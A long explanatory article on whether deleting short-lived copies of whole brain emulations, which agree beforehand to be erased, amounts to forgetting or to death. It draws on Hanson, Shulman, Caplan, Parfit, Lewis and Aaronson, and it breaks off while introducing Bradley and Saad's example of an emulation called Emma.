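# Short-lived task copies that agree in advance to be deleted

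## What short-lived task copies are and why they have been proposed

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a person's mind as software. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Anyone with spare hardware could copy an emulation, including its memories and skills, and writers on the subject have paid most attention to this possibility. An emulated worker could copy herself to do one task, having agreed beforehand that her employer would erase the copy when the task was done.

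Several authors have predicted that short-lived copies would be common. People disagree about whether erasing a copy would count as a death, and about whether the copy's agreement would excuse it if it did. The original proposals barely discuss either question because they focus mostly on what would be profitable.

### Emulations, copies and saved states

The economist Robin Hanson described how an emulation might come about in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) change state when their neighbours act on them. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the unit models were good enough, the brain model would respond to the same inputs with the same outputs as the original.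 Researchers would not need a theory of thought, and Hanson compared the process to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. He granted that some people would doubt whether the model felt anything, but replied that it would at least have to act as though it did.

Nobody had emulated a human brain by late 2026, and forecasts of when anyone might do so differ widely. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) cites a 2008 roadmap whose estimates suggested that emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century. In a 2016 exchange with Hanson on the economics site Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan was willing to believe in a 1% chance of it within a hundred years.

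To copy an emulation, an operator would read out the state of the running model and write it to a second machine while the first kept running. The two minds would be identical for an instant, then diverge as they had different experiences. The *original* is the emulation that carries on after the copy is gone. A *task copy* is a copy that someone starts for one task and intends to delete afterwards. An operator could also save the state as a *snapshot* without running it. Any number of copies could start from the snapshot, the same day or years later, and each would continue from the saved state.

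When a task copy finishes its task, it can be deleted, archived or retired. *Deletion* means stopping the copy and erasing its state, so that nobody can restart it. *Archiving* means stopping the copy but keeping its state. *Retirement* means letting the copy keep running, usually at a much slower speed. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* (2016), his forecast of a society of emulations, that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so retiring a copy at a slow speed is cheap.

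### Mara and her copy

Suppose Mara is an emulated contract lawyer, and a client has sent in a long supply contract for checking. At 9:00 Mara and her firm agree that the firm will copy her, have the copy review the contract, and then delete the copy. At 9:01 the firm makes the copy. The copy works for ten subjective hours, meaning ten hours as it experiences them, and sends in its notes. The firm then deletes it. Mara, who has spent the time on other things, carries on. She receives the notes but has no memory of writing them.

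| Moment | Time, at human speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | 9:00 | Mara, the only Mara there is, says yes to the copying and to the deletion |
| The waking | 9:01 | The copy starts, remembering that it said yes a minute ago |
| The work | 9:01 to 19:01 | The copy reviews the contract while Mara does something else |
| The ending | 19:01 | The firm stops the copy and erases its state |

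The clock times are for a copy that runs at human speed. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, the ten hours would pass in 36 seconds and the firm would delete the copy before 9:02.

Mara's yes at 9:00 is the *prior agreement*, the only consent anyone asks for. A *final consent*, which someone gives or confirms immediately before the ending, would have to come from the copy at 19:01. Assisted dying law has a loosely similar arrangement, the *advance request*, in which a person asks for an assisted death that a doctor will carry out after the person has lost the capacity to decide. Mara's copy, however, has lost no capacity, and at 19:01 it can decide things as well as she can.

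Instead of starting a single copy, the firm can save a snapshot of Mara at 9:01 and start a copy from it whenever a contract comes in. To every copy, it feels like the same morning, and each wakes equally fresh, with the same recent memory of agreeing to be deleted. An agreement that took Mara a minute now covers thousands of copies and their deletions. Mara might later regret agreeing, but new copies would still wake up having just agreed.

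### From risky ventures to planned endings

In a 1994 essay, Hanson describes a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for making a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start from scratch, perhaps owing a loan for its own hardware. Hanson thought she might accept if she judged that the copy would find its life worth living on what it could earn. Even if only a few lawyers reasoned this way, they would keep copying themselves until the wage for contract work fell close to the lowest that any of them would take. Unlike a short-lived task copy, this copy would be a new colleague, with no plan to delete it.

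In the essay, a copy's ending is a business risk. Hanson imagined copies made for ventures that would probably fail but could be very profitable. If the venture failed, the copy would be unable to pay for its hardware and would face what he called eviction from its brain and body. Many people would refuse such ventures because they would see this as death. Others would think it not much worse than forgetting an evening, and Hanson expected selection to favour them because they would take profitable risks that the first group refused.

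By 2016, Hanson was describing task copies whose ending was planned from the start. He called them "spurs", and on the website of *The Age of Em* he defines them as "copies created at workday's start, and retired or ended by its conclusion". He expects spurs to do most of the work in an economy of emulations. He gives the same two outcomes in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, where he says most emulations would be spurs that last a few hours before they "end or retire". Mara's copy is ended, which is the less generous outcome, because a spur whose employer retires it keeps running, slowly, for as long as the civilisation around it stays stable enough to maintain the machine.

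The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed Hanson's economy for a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes a passage headed "Voluntary slavery, casual death". *Superintelligence 18*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarizes the central point: because emulations would be so cheap to copy, it would often be convenient to make one and later turn it off, "in a sense killing a person". In Bostrom's passage, employers or owners decide when to end the workers, who need not have agreed to anything. Willingness is a trait that investors look for when they choose whom to copy. Bostrom was describing where a lightly regulated market might lead, not recommending it, and he left open whether the workers would enjoy their lives.

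### What the deletions would buy

People tire, get bored and sleep, so they get less done in an average hour than in their best one. Shulman based his case on this gap. He suggested saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the snapshot from its most productive moment. For each short job, an operator would start a copy from that snapshot, let it do the job, and delete it at once so that another fresh copy could use the computing power. For a longer job, one copy would first learn whatever the job requires. The operator would then take a new snapshot and start further copies from it, each doing a piece of the job. Shulman thought this approach might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so.

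In Mara's case, the copy might read the contract until 11:01. The firm would then take a snapshot and start forty copies from it, one for each chapter. All forty would remember the agreement at 9:00 and two hours of reading. They would be copies of Mara's copy, and Mara herself would never have been in the state they started from.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a worker is productive for 8 hours in 24, at an average of 60% of peak. A machine that runs this worker around the clock yields 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 hours of peak work a day. If the same machine runs a succession of fresh one-hour copies, each at its peak, it yields 24 hours, five times as much, but requires 24 deletions a day. The gain per deletion is (24 − 4.8) ÷ 24 = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes, of peak work.

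Hanson gives a smaller saving for spurs, "a factor of two or three" in costs. Part of the difference may be that he starts from emulations who are already workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours in each subjective day, so there is less idle time to cut. In the table below, the 12-hour day is Hanson's, but the percentages and the briefing time are made up for illustration.

| Worker kept running | Peak hours a day | Gain from 24 one-hour copies | Gain if each copy loses 15 minutes to briefing |
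|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours at 60% of peak | 4.8 | 5.0 times | 3.75 times |
| 12 hours at 80% of peak | 9.6 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* quotes Hanson's reasoning for why a spur would work for about an hour. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so people need to spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks, with not much more than an hour or two between them. On those figures, an hour's work lowers performance by 6%, and six minutes' rest restores it. Because this loss is small, most of the saving from spurs would have to come from skipping sleep and leisure. The reviewer's own example is an emulated surgeon whose operations are unrelated to one another. The surgeon gets one good night's sleep and is then saved as a snapshot. Each copy works until it is tired,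 finishes its last operation and is deleted, and a new copy starts from the snapshot, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again.

Hanson and Bostrom both acknowledge a drawback of the method, which is that a deleted copy takes whatever it learned with it. Bostrom pointed out that nobody could write a book with no memory of the previous day's pages, whereas a trained customer service agent might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. He therefore imagined that some emulations would run for years and learn, and that the best of them would serve as templates for the millions of short-lived copies that did the day's work. Mara's review falls somewhere between the two examples. The copy's notes survive, but if it noticed at hour six that this client always hides penalties in the schedules and didn't write that down, Mara will have to notice it again.

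It is less clear that any of this requires deletion. Stopping the copy is enough to give the employer the processor back, and the copy could then be archived for the price of storage. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, which suggests that storage would be cheap compared with running time. That doesn't settle whether archiving every copy would be affordable, because keeping saved states forever is a separate expense from making them, and it grows with each copy. Still, the productivity argument supports short working lives much better than it supports erasing people at the end of them.

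### Loyalty and secrets

Shulman also proposed short lives as a way to keep copies' loyalties from changing. An employer could test one saved emulation exhaustively, with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software, until it clearly understood that emulation's loyalties. Every copy from the same snapshot would start with the same loyalties, but experience changes people. Shulman therefore suggested that the copies could "consent to deletion after a limited time", before their values had diverged, and that fresh copies of the tested state could replace them.

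Shulman thought a state could staff an army or a police force from a single snapshot without any ideological drift. Rival powers could admit teams of treaty inspectors to their territory if the inspectors regularly reverted to an earlier saved state, because they could not pass on what they no longer remembered. He did not think the technique was safe, because the same police force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Bostrom's passage includes a similar use, in which employers reset workers in sensitive posts so that they have no time to form a conspiracy.

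Hanson is more interested in secrets than in loyalty. He expects spurs to be useful in counselling, auditing and law enforcement. For example, a police spur could go through someone's private records, report only the violations it found, and then end. He also describes a "safe", a sealed setting for two spurs that lets out a single bit of information. If you and I each send a spur inside, mine can tell yours everything I know, and yours can send back only a yes or no on whether you would agree with me if you knew it too.

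Archiving is a much worse substitute for deletion here, because someone could restart a stored copy that has read the private records and expose them. A client who cares about confidentiality therefore has a real reason to insist on erasure. Archiving does prevent value drift, since an archived inspector stays as loyal as she was when she stopped. But a copy whose values shift while it runs might also change its mind about the deletion, and an employer would consider that when deciding how long a copy should live.

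### Why competition might spread the practice

Shulman argued that emulations willing to agree to such terms would not stay rare. He expected an unregulated market to be dominated by "superorganisms", his term for groups of related emulations who will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The argument is that as long as an emulation can earn more than its hardware costs, somebody has a reason to make another copy. The copies compete for jobs, which lowers wages, and for computers, which raises rents, until an emulation's wage just covers the cost of running it. At that point, even a modestly more productive lineage can outbid all the others for computers. Lineages that accept deletion would be more productive because of peak-state copying. They could also keep improving by trying different ways of training on thousands of copies, keeping the best performers as the next template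 and deleting the rest. Emulations that refused deletion and had only their wages to live on could no longer afford the hardware they need to exist.

Suppose, using the invented figures above, that rents rise to what a willing lineage can pay, which is the market value of 24 peak hours per machine per day. An unwilling worker who produces 4.8 peak hours would earn a fifth of the rent. Even Hanson's workaholics, who produce 9.6 peak hours, would fall 60% short.

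Shulman supports his starting point, that human productivity varies a lot, with studies of sleep loss, rest breaks and errors on long shifts. The rest of his argument is largely assumption. He assumes a perfectly competitive market with unlimited copying. He also assumes that much valuable work divides into short pieces, and the advantage shrinks if it doesn't. Finally, he assumes that some capable people would be willing to be copied on these terms. This is probably the safest assumption, because he can allow for many motives, from a relaxed view of personal survival to the attitude of a soldier who would give her life for her country. His argument doesn't depend on whether willingness selected by the market amounts to valid consent.

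Shulman also assumes that regulation would fail. A country could forbid the practice, but he expected economies of emulations to double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed it would soon have a preponderance of economic and military power. Other governments would give way unless some form of global governance stopped the race. Without such rapid growth, regulators would face only ordinary competitive pressure, which governments sometimes resist. Caplan, writing on Econlib, attacked Hanson's similar growth forecast. He said that even if emulations arrived, one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that world output would start to double every month. He predicted, without having polled them, that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

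Shulman also leaves out Hanson's option of retirement when he contrasts emulations that accept deletion with self-concerned ones that would rather escape. A worker who would never agree to deletion might agree to stop work after an hour and retire, running at a very slow speed. Her lineage would be nearly as productive as one that accepts deletion, less the cost of the retirements. If that cost is small, competition would favour short working lives without favouring deletion very strongly.

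### Caplan's objection that emulations would be slaves

All of this assumes that an emulation is in a position to agree, which Caplan doubted. In his first critique of *The Age of Em*, on Econlib in June 2016, he asked why anyone choosing whom to copy would not pick the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also asked why the emulations' creators would not motivate them with threats of pain and sudden death. An emulation, unlike a free worker, may be unable to leave an employer who hurts it.

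Hanson replied that he had never claimed emulations would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He said research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Caplan answered in their follow-up on Econlib that this research covers people who are free to quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution if they failed, and produced a bomb quickly.

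Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and wrote about it in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that control over a person's pain, actions and income are separate rights, which owners have combined in different ways. Full control, with pain routinely used to force effort, suited galleys, mines and plantations. For complex jobs, where a worker's judgement and motivation matter, owners did better by leaving the worker some discretion and some income, or by holding a debt and otherwise leaving the worker alone. Most emulation jobs would be complex, he argued, so "Debt should be good enough." He acknowledged that this was not guaranteed, since some jobs would probably favour full control, attitudes to slavery might change, and a single enslaved emulation, if talented enough, could supply the copies for an entire sector.

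Caplan (2016) replied in July with a five-step argument. He argued that most humans, and their legal systems, would not regard emulations as human, and that humans would at first control whom to copy and into what circumstances. Moral and legal barriers aside, he held, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that an owner doesn't know what they are capable of, and so wastes punishments on people who could not have done better. Copying removes that ignorance, because an owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and hold all the others to that standard. Finally, he saw little reason to expect owners to lose control later, since emulations bred for docility would not rebel. He concluded that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves".

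Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that the fourth step works only if tasks are uniform over long stretches of the emulations' own time. A human owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would see them only once every three or four of their years, about as often as a shipowner once heard from sailors on the longest voyages. Caplan's first step is harder to dismiss, because it is a prediction about human sympathy and nothing in the economics of slavery refutes it.

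Hanson argues that an owner gains little from enslaving an emulated worker whose wage barely covers the cost of her hardware. Bostrom starts from the same premise and concludes that it hardly matters whether such a worker is enslaved or free, because she gets only the necessities either way. But it does matter when a worker is asked to agree in advance to be deleted, because an owner who controls her pain can force her to agree, while a free worker at subsistence can refuse, at the risk of losing the income that keeps her running.

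Caplan, who was not discussing agreed deletion, was untroubled by his prediction because he thinks emulations would not be conscious and would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". Someone who accepts his prediction but not his view of consciousness would have to expect a far grimmer future than any Hanson describes. Mara's case is at the opposite extreme, because she can refuse at 9:00, keep her job and review the contract herself.

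## The view that ending a copy is forgetting, not death

If Mara says yes, the simplest reason she could give is that she will lose very little. Hanson's 1994 essay makes this point by comparing a copy's ending to a party that people can't remember "because they were too drunk", and says that "they" would lose only their experiences since the copying. Hanson put the word "they" in quotation marks, and much of the dispute is about whom the word refers to.

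Shulman reported the comparison using a slightly different case, in which an operator deletes an emulation and replaces it with a copy saved the night before, so someone wakes up with a gap in her memory. Mara's case fits the comparison less well, because she has been running all along and has no gap. Hanson addresses her situation more directly in his summary of *The Age of Em*, where he predicts that emulations would see a copy that ends after a short task as "a part of them they choose not to remember".

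That is a forecast of what emulations would believe. Competition can spread a false belief as easily as a true one, so the forecast does not show that the view is true. The best arguments for the view come from the philosophy of personal identity.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people misunderstand what they want when they want to survive. They think they want a future person to be numerically identical to them, meaning one and the same person, which is different from being exactly alike. *The unimportance of identity* gives the example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Likewise, Mara and her copy are exactly alike at 9:01, but there are two of them.

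Parfit thought that psychological continuity is what matters. He defined it in terms of direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. Two people at different times are *strongly connected* if they share enough of these connections (Parfit suggested at least half the number that normally hold from one day to the next). *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being ten is still continuous with the girl she was, because each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

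Parfit supported this with a case of division. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and each half is enough to carry his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived as the person who woke up. When both work, he can't be identical to both people, since they are not identical to each other, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. He is therefore neither, yet his relation to each is the same as it would have been if the other operation had failed. Parfit thought it absurd to call a double success a death, and concluded that continuity is what matters.

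Parfit was not writing about emulated workers, but someone who accepts his conclusion can apply it to Mara's copy as follows.

1. What matters in survival is that somebody later is psychologically continuous with you, whether or not that person is numerically you.
2. The cause of the continuity doesn't matter, so a copying machine will do as well as a living brain.
3. At 9:01, all the copy's memories, plans and traits are also Mara's, and they carry on in Mara after the firm deletes the copy.
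4. The deletion therefore removes only what the copy has added since 9:01, which is ten hours of memories and any changes of mind that came with them.
5. A person who loses ten hours of memories and nothing else has forgotten something. She hasn't died.
6. Deleting the copy is therefore about as bad as forgetting ten hours.

The paper *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* explains that Parfit thought physical relations were important to identity only because mental events need some physical medium. If that is right, it makes no difference that the copy and Mara run on separate hardware.

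### The sleeping pill and the branch line

Parfit took sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour, and in the morning he remembered nothing of the second half of it. During that half hour, Parfit wrote, he was on a "psychological branch-line" that would end when he fell asleep. He was continuous with his past self but not with his future self. If he solved a practical problem in that time, he had to write himself a letter, as he would to another person, because he wouldn't remember his decision in the morning. He once found such a letter under his razor.

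Nobody thinks a person dies when they take one of these pills. Mara's copy is in much the same position at 18:30, and the notes it sends in serve the same purpose as the letter under the razor.

The term "branch-line" comes from a story Parfit tells about travel to Mars. A scanner on Earth records every detail of his body and brain while destroying them, and a machine on Mars builds a Replica from the record. In the *Branch-Line Case*, a newer scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He can talk to his Replica, who has forty years ahead of him and will feel nothing when Parfit's heart fails. Parfit thought he should regard having a Replica as about as good as ordinary survival, though he granted that it is natural to think his prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death.

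| | Sleeping pill | Branch-Line Case | Mara's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nobody will remember | Half an hour awake | A few days on Earth | Ten hours of work |
| Who carries on | The sleeper | The Replica | Mara |
| Does the same brain carry on? | Yes | No | No |
| Do the two exist at the same time? | No | Yes | Yes |

In the Branch-Line Case the original dies and the copy lives, while in Mara's case the copy dies and the original lives. If only continuity matters, it makes no difference which one dies. The last row of the table is a bigger problem. Parfit admitted that the sleeping-pill case has no equivalent to talking with a Replica who is alive at the same time.

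To fill the gap, Parfit used another imagined case, in which he can divide his own mind. Near the end of a physics exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last problem. He separates the halves of his brain for ten minutes, tries one method in each, and then reunites them to write up the better answer. During the division, he knows in each half that he is also thinking in the other, but he has no access to those thoughts. This is very close to what Mara's firm wants from a copy, except that Parfit's two streams rejoin, so he keeps both lines of work.

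A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias addresses the overlap more directly. The commenter argued that perfectly erasing someone's memories is the same as deleting her and restarting from a backup, which is the same as branching and quickly deleting the branch. The commenter then asked at what point this becomes killing, and why.

The same steps apply to Mara's case. Suppose she reviews the contract herself, and at 19:01 the firm resets her to her state at 9:01. She has forgotten the day. Resetting an emulation overwrites its running state with a saved one, so the firm could just as well stop the model, erase it and start the saved state on the same machine, or on a different one. Finally, it could start the saved state at 9:01 instead of waiting until 19:01, which is the arrangement Mara agreed to. Anyone who counts only this last version as a death has to explain how starting Mara earlier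 harmed the worker who did the review, who would notice no difference.

The commenter saw one way to resist the argument, which is to say that a perfect memory wipe kills someone, although an ordinary, imperfect one does not. An opponent could start from the final version, where the copy is plainly somebody other than Mara, and reason back to the view that resetting an emulation may be less harmless than it looks. This position is consistent, but it implies that resetting an emulation by one second kills someone.

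### Lewis and the wish that one of us survives

The philosopher David Lewis thought Parfit had given up on identity too quickly. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), he treated a person as a whole life of brief stages linked by continuity. When somebody divides, two people have existed all along and shared their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this account, two people said yes at 9:00 and shared every thought until the copying, after which one lives for years and the other ends at 19:01.

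Parfit objected with a case in which one branch dies soon after the division. The short-lived person wanted to survive and didn't. But before the division he was continuous with someone who would live for a long time, so he had what Parfit thinks matters. It still seems possible, then, to have what matters without being identical to the person who lives on.

Lewis answered in a postscript, published with the essay in his *Philosophical Papers* (1983). He argued that before the division, the shared stages do the thinking for both people, so neither can have a wish about "me" that leaves the other out. If they know the division is coming, they can only wish for something about "us", either that both survive or that at least one does. If the long-lived branch survives, the weaker wish comes true for both people, including the one who dies.

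This describes Mara's position at 9:00 quite well. She knows that one branch will end, and she agrees because the other will carry on. If she wants at least one of them to survive, she gets that. The same reasoning works if the firm starts a thousand copies from the snapshot, as long as Mara keeps running.

But Lewis's reply covers only wishes people have before the copying. From 9:01 the copy thinks for itself, and when it thinks "let me survive", "me" refers to one person. That wish fails at 19:01. Lewis also never denied that the short-lived person dies. His argument makes the death easier for someone in Mara's position to accept in advance, but it doesn't turn the death into forgetting or give her a reason to prefer the weaker wish. Someone who wanted every branch to survive would be making no mistake that Lewis identifies, and she would presumably refuse to be copied on these terms.

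### What philosophers have told pollsters

The PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers have twice included a question about Parfit's teletransporter. In 2009, about 36% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and about 31% towards the view that the traveller dies. In 2020, about 35% chose survival and 40% death, though that survey covered a broader group, so the change may partly reflect who was asked. The 2020 survey also included a question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain. About 27% said the person survives and 54% that the person dies.

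In both questions, the procedure destroys the original and leaves one successor, and respondents are asked whether the successor is the same person. The uploading result looks bad for emulations in general, but neither question covers a copy whose original lives on. In Mara's case, someone has certainly survived, and the question is what happened to the one who didn't. Shulman noted that the 2009 survey asked only about a person's later "descendants", not about "copy-siblings" who come from a common ancestor. He still took the answers as a sign that many people would accept a broad account of survival.

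The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) uses the case of uploading that leaves the original brain intact to set out the argument for pessimism about surviving an upload. If the original person is still there, the upload seems to be someone else, and it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make the upload the same person.

The survey questions are also about identity, which Parfit thought was the wrong thing to care about. A philosopher could answer "death" and still step into the machine, believing that having a Replica is about as good as surviving. So the figures don't show how many philosophers think a copy's ending is like forgetting, though they suggest that an employer can't assume most people would see it that way.

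### Aaronson's exception for the last copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a lenient view of deletion that does not depend on any theory of survival. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner", and considers it worse if what is lost was valuable, took a long time to create or would be hard to replace. He therefore thinks deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, because it deprives everyone else of something irreplaceable. He thinks deletion is at worst like property damage if other copies exist, since someone could restore the lost copy from a backup.

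Exolymph (2016), a blog by Sonya Mann, quotes a later version in which Aaronson imagines ten copies of an AI program. Deleting five of them, he says, seems "at most like assault, or some sort of misdemeanor offense". Mann replies that if there were ten conscious copies of her, killing five would obviously be wrong, however alike they were. Aaronson would not accept her starting point. He sees an advantage in not referring to anyone's first-person experience, because we may never be able to tell whether an emulation has any. The drawback is that his account explains the wrong of murder entirely by what other people lose, which implies that killing a hermit whose thoughts would never have reached anybody would hardly matter.

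Aaronson's rule also doesn't clearly permit Mara's firm to delete the copy. At 19:01, a backup from 9:01 would restore everything except the ten hours, which no other copy has. By his principle, erasing them is an irreversible loss, though a small one. Archiving the copy would avoid that loss. His exception for owners might excuse the deletion, but then someone has to decide whether the ten hours belong to Mara, to the copy or to the firm.

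Both Aaronson's rule and the comparison with forgetting depend on Mara still existing. Suppose a fire destroys her hardware and all her backups at 15:00. The copy is now the last one, and deleting it at 19:01 would erase all that remained of Mara. The copy may know nothing about the fire, and its last four hours may be just as they would have been without it. People who hold the forgetting view accept that the fire makes the deletion worse, since they think a deletion is only as bad as the loss of what does not survive elsewhere. On this view, a firm should check that the original still exists before each deletion.

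### Whether anyone wakes up

Forgetting a party doesn't seem to matter much because the person who forgets it is still alive the next day. The copy doesn't survive its deletion, and although Mara does, she never had the copy's experiences.

A follower of Parfit would reply that the same is true of the half hour after the sleeping pill. The person who wakes up carries on from an earlier point, as Mara does, and isn't continuous with the person who lay there thinking. Anyone who insists that the copy needs a later moment *of its own* is assuming that identity matters, and the case of division was meant to show that it doesn't.

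This reply is weaker than it looks, because the pill case allows two explanations. We may not mind the lost half hour because the sleeper's memories and character carry on from before it, or because the same living brain carries on through it. If Parfit learns during the half hour that he will have toothache in the morning, he will surely dread it, even though he won't remember the warning. If the copy learns at 19:00 that Mara will have toothache at 20:00, it might feel sorry for her, but it is much less clear that it would dread the pain as its own. If it wouldn't, the pill case gives the copy little comfort, and the whole argument depends on division and teletransportation, about which philosophers disagree.

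Parfit could answer that dread is a poor guide. He thought our ordinary attitude to the future rests on a false belief that being the same person is a deep fact beyond the physical and psychological connections. Without that belief, the copy might care about Mara's evening nearly as much as Parfit cares about his own morning. Parfit reported that his death troubled him less once he accepted the theory. His case shows that someone can live with the view, but an employer would be unwise to expect every copy to do so in the short time before it is deleted.

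A more radical reply denies that anyone has a next day in the sense we imagine. Cold Takes' *What counts as death* defends the idea that other people, who have much in common with us, are constantly replacing us, and that copying and teletransportation are further cases of this. The post concedes that many people would be horrified to think they stop existing every second, and suggests that they try believing it for a week. The difficulty for Mara's copy is that its final self, unlike everyone else's present self, has no successor who remembers it. A commenter on Overcoming Bias who holds much the same view accepts this, and compares the one who ends to a person standing at the end of a line.

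Followers of Parfit can also answer the objection that deletion wastes ten hours of experience and learning. They can treat the learning as a practical matter, because it is lost only if the copy leaves it out of the notes, just as Parfit's decision would have been lost without the letter. A good evening was good even if nobody remembers it, so the experience keeps the value it had. By the same reasoning, deletion doesn't undo ten hours of fear or boredom, and the comparison with a forgotten party doesn't entitle an employer to treat a copy badly while it works.

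### Ten minutes, ten hours or ten years

The copy adds something to Mara's life every minute it runs, so longer tasks mean greater losses. The comparison with forgetting is most convincing at ten minutes. One of Mann's readers at Exolymph wrote that making a copy and deleting the original a second later is equivalent to forgetting a second of memories, and ten minutes isn't much more. At ten hours, the copy loses a working day, which is more than most drinkers forget but still a tiny part of a life.

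After ten years, it is hard to call ending the copy forgetting. The copy may have changed profession, married another emulation and come to disagree with Mara about most things. If both have run at the same speed, Mara has changed too, and they have twenty years of separate experience between them. If the copy ran at a thousand times human speed and Mara at human speed, its ten years would take less than four days. Mara would hardly have changed, but she would know nothing of the copy's marriage.

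A defender could keep the analogy and say that deleting this copy is as bad as ten years' amnesia. When an accident erases a person's memory of the last ten years, we don't say she has died, though we think something terrible has happened to her. On this answer, no deletion is a death while Mara lives, but some are far worse than a lost evening. An employer would need a much better reason for those than a reviewed contract.

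The other answer is that the connections between Mara and the copy gradually weaken. Parfit thought that connectedness matters as well as continuity, and connectedness comes in degrees. As the copy diverges from what Mara was at 9:01, less of what the copy has become continues in Mara, and at some point its ending is better described as a death than as forgetting. Defenders who give this answer will be asked where that point is.

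Parfit offered a reply in an earlier essay (1973). We speak of someone as either being your relative or not, yet some relatives are much closer than others. In Parfit's terms, the fact of being a relative has no degrees "in its logic" but does have them in its nature. "Death" may be a similar word. We use it as if every ending either was a death or wasn't, but what it describes could range gradually from the loss of ten minutes to the loss of a whole life. If so, there is no exact point at which forgetting becomes dying, and a view isn't defective because it fails to find one.

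Parfit's measure of strong connectedness sets a threshold at half of the normal day-to-day connections. This doesn't settle the matter, because he chose the fraction himself and admitted that nobody could define precisely what counts as enough. Similarly, one Overcoming Bias commenter suggested counting all branches "less than x apart" as one person, so that pruning some of them would not be murder, but gave no value for x.

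Hours are a rough measure of how far two branches have separated. Another commenter there argued that even two hours could be too long if they changed how someone saw herself, such as through a religious revelation that made her abandon all her plans. The commenter thought a copy's situation might have this effect, since the copy spends its time knowing that the original means to destroy whatever is unique to it. A follower of Parfit can agree that such a change makes the deletion worse. The firm would then have to consider what happened to the copy during the task as well as how long it ran.

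A legislature could still limit how many subjective days a copy may run before its agreed deletion, just as laws set a voting age even though people mature gradually. A one-week limit would allow Hanson's one-day spurs, but it would prevent an employer from extending the same copy's run a day at a time for ten years and then comparing its deletion to forgetting an evening.

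## The view that each deleted copy is a person who dies

People who hold this view think that the copy is a person in its own right from 9:01, that the firm kills this person at 19:01, and that the firm needs a reason good enough to justify killing someone. They say Mara's survival isn't such a reason, any more than a man's survival excuses the murder of his identical twin. On the forgetting view, by contrast, a firm judges a deletion by what Mara will lack afterwards.

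### Two people from 9:01

By 9:05 the copy is reading a contract and Mara is doing something else. If the copy gets a headache, Mara doesn't feel it. If the two played chess, neither would know the other's next move, though each might guess it well.

Lawyers would probably have to treat two copies as separate people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says contract law would need rules for cases where somebody copies one of the parties. He adds that copies would be obvious witnesses at each other's trials because they know so much about each other.

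Guilt also seems to belong to one of them at a time. Suppose the copy leaks the client's prices to a rival at noon. Few people would want to punish Mara, who was elsewhere and knew nothing about it. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious AI person called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident in August. Her successor, Shriya-2, starts from a backup made in March. If Shriya committed a crime in July, Shriya-2 could argue that she shouldn't go to prison for it. If someone had put the March backup into a second body straight away, she could say, nobody would blame her for what the other Shriya did in July, and only a delay separates that case from hers. One of Schwitzgebel's readers objected that people could then commit crimes and restore themselves to escape punishment. Deterrence may be a good reason to punish Shriya-2, but it doesn't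 show that she committed the crime.

Shriya-2 appeals to Mara's case, in which two people are running from the start. If the copy alone can be guilty of the leak, it is hard to maintain that Mara was the only person the firm could have killed.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether an exact or nearly exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the original. Their doubt is most reasonable at 9:01, when the two minds match completely. After that, the copy has experiences that Mara lacks. Someone who thinks separate experiences make a separate person would then count the copy as one, even if its character hadn't changed. A follower of Parfit could agree that the copy is a separate person but deny that this is what matters. So the two sides may agree that somebody ends at 19:01 but disagree about whether her loss matters much when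 nearly everything about her continues in somebody else.

### Emma and the charge of wrongful destruction

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, use the story of an emulation called Emma to argue that deleting copies wrongs them. In 2080 a company, OpenMind, builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so unlike Mara she is not modeled on one person. OpenMind trains and tests her for millions of subjective years. It erases her memories when she makes choices it dislikes and often returns her to earlier, more productive states. It finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. It also lets her divide a problem into parts and give each part to a copy that lasts just long enough to solve it and report the answer.

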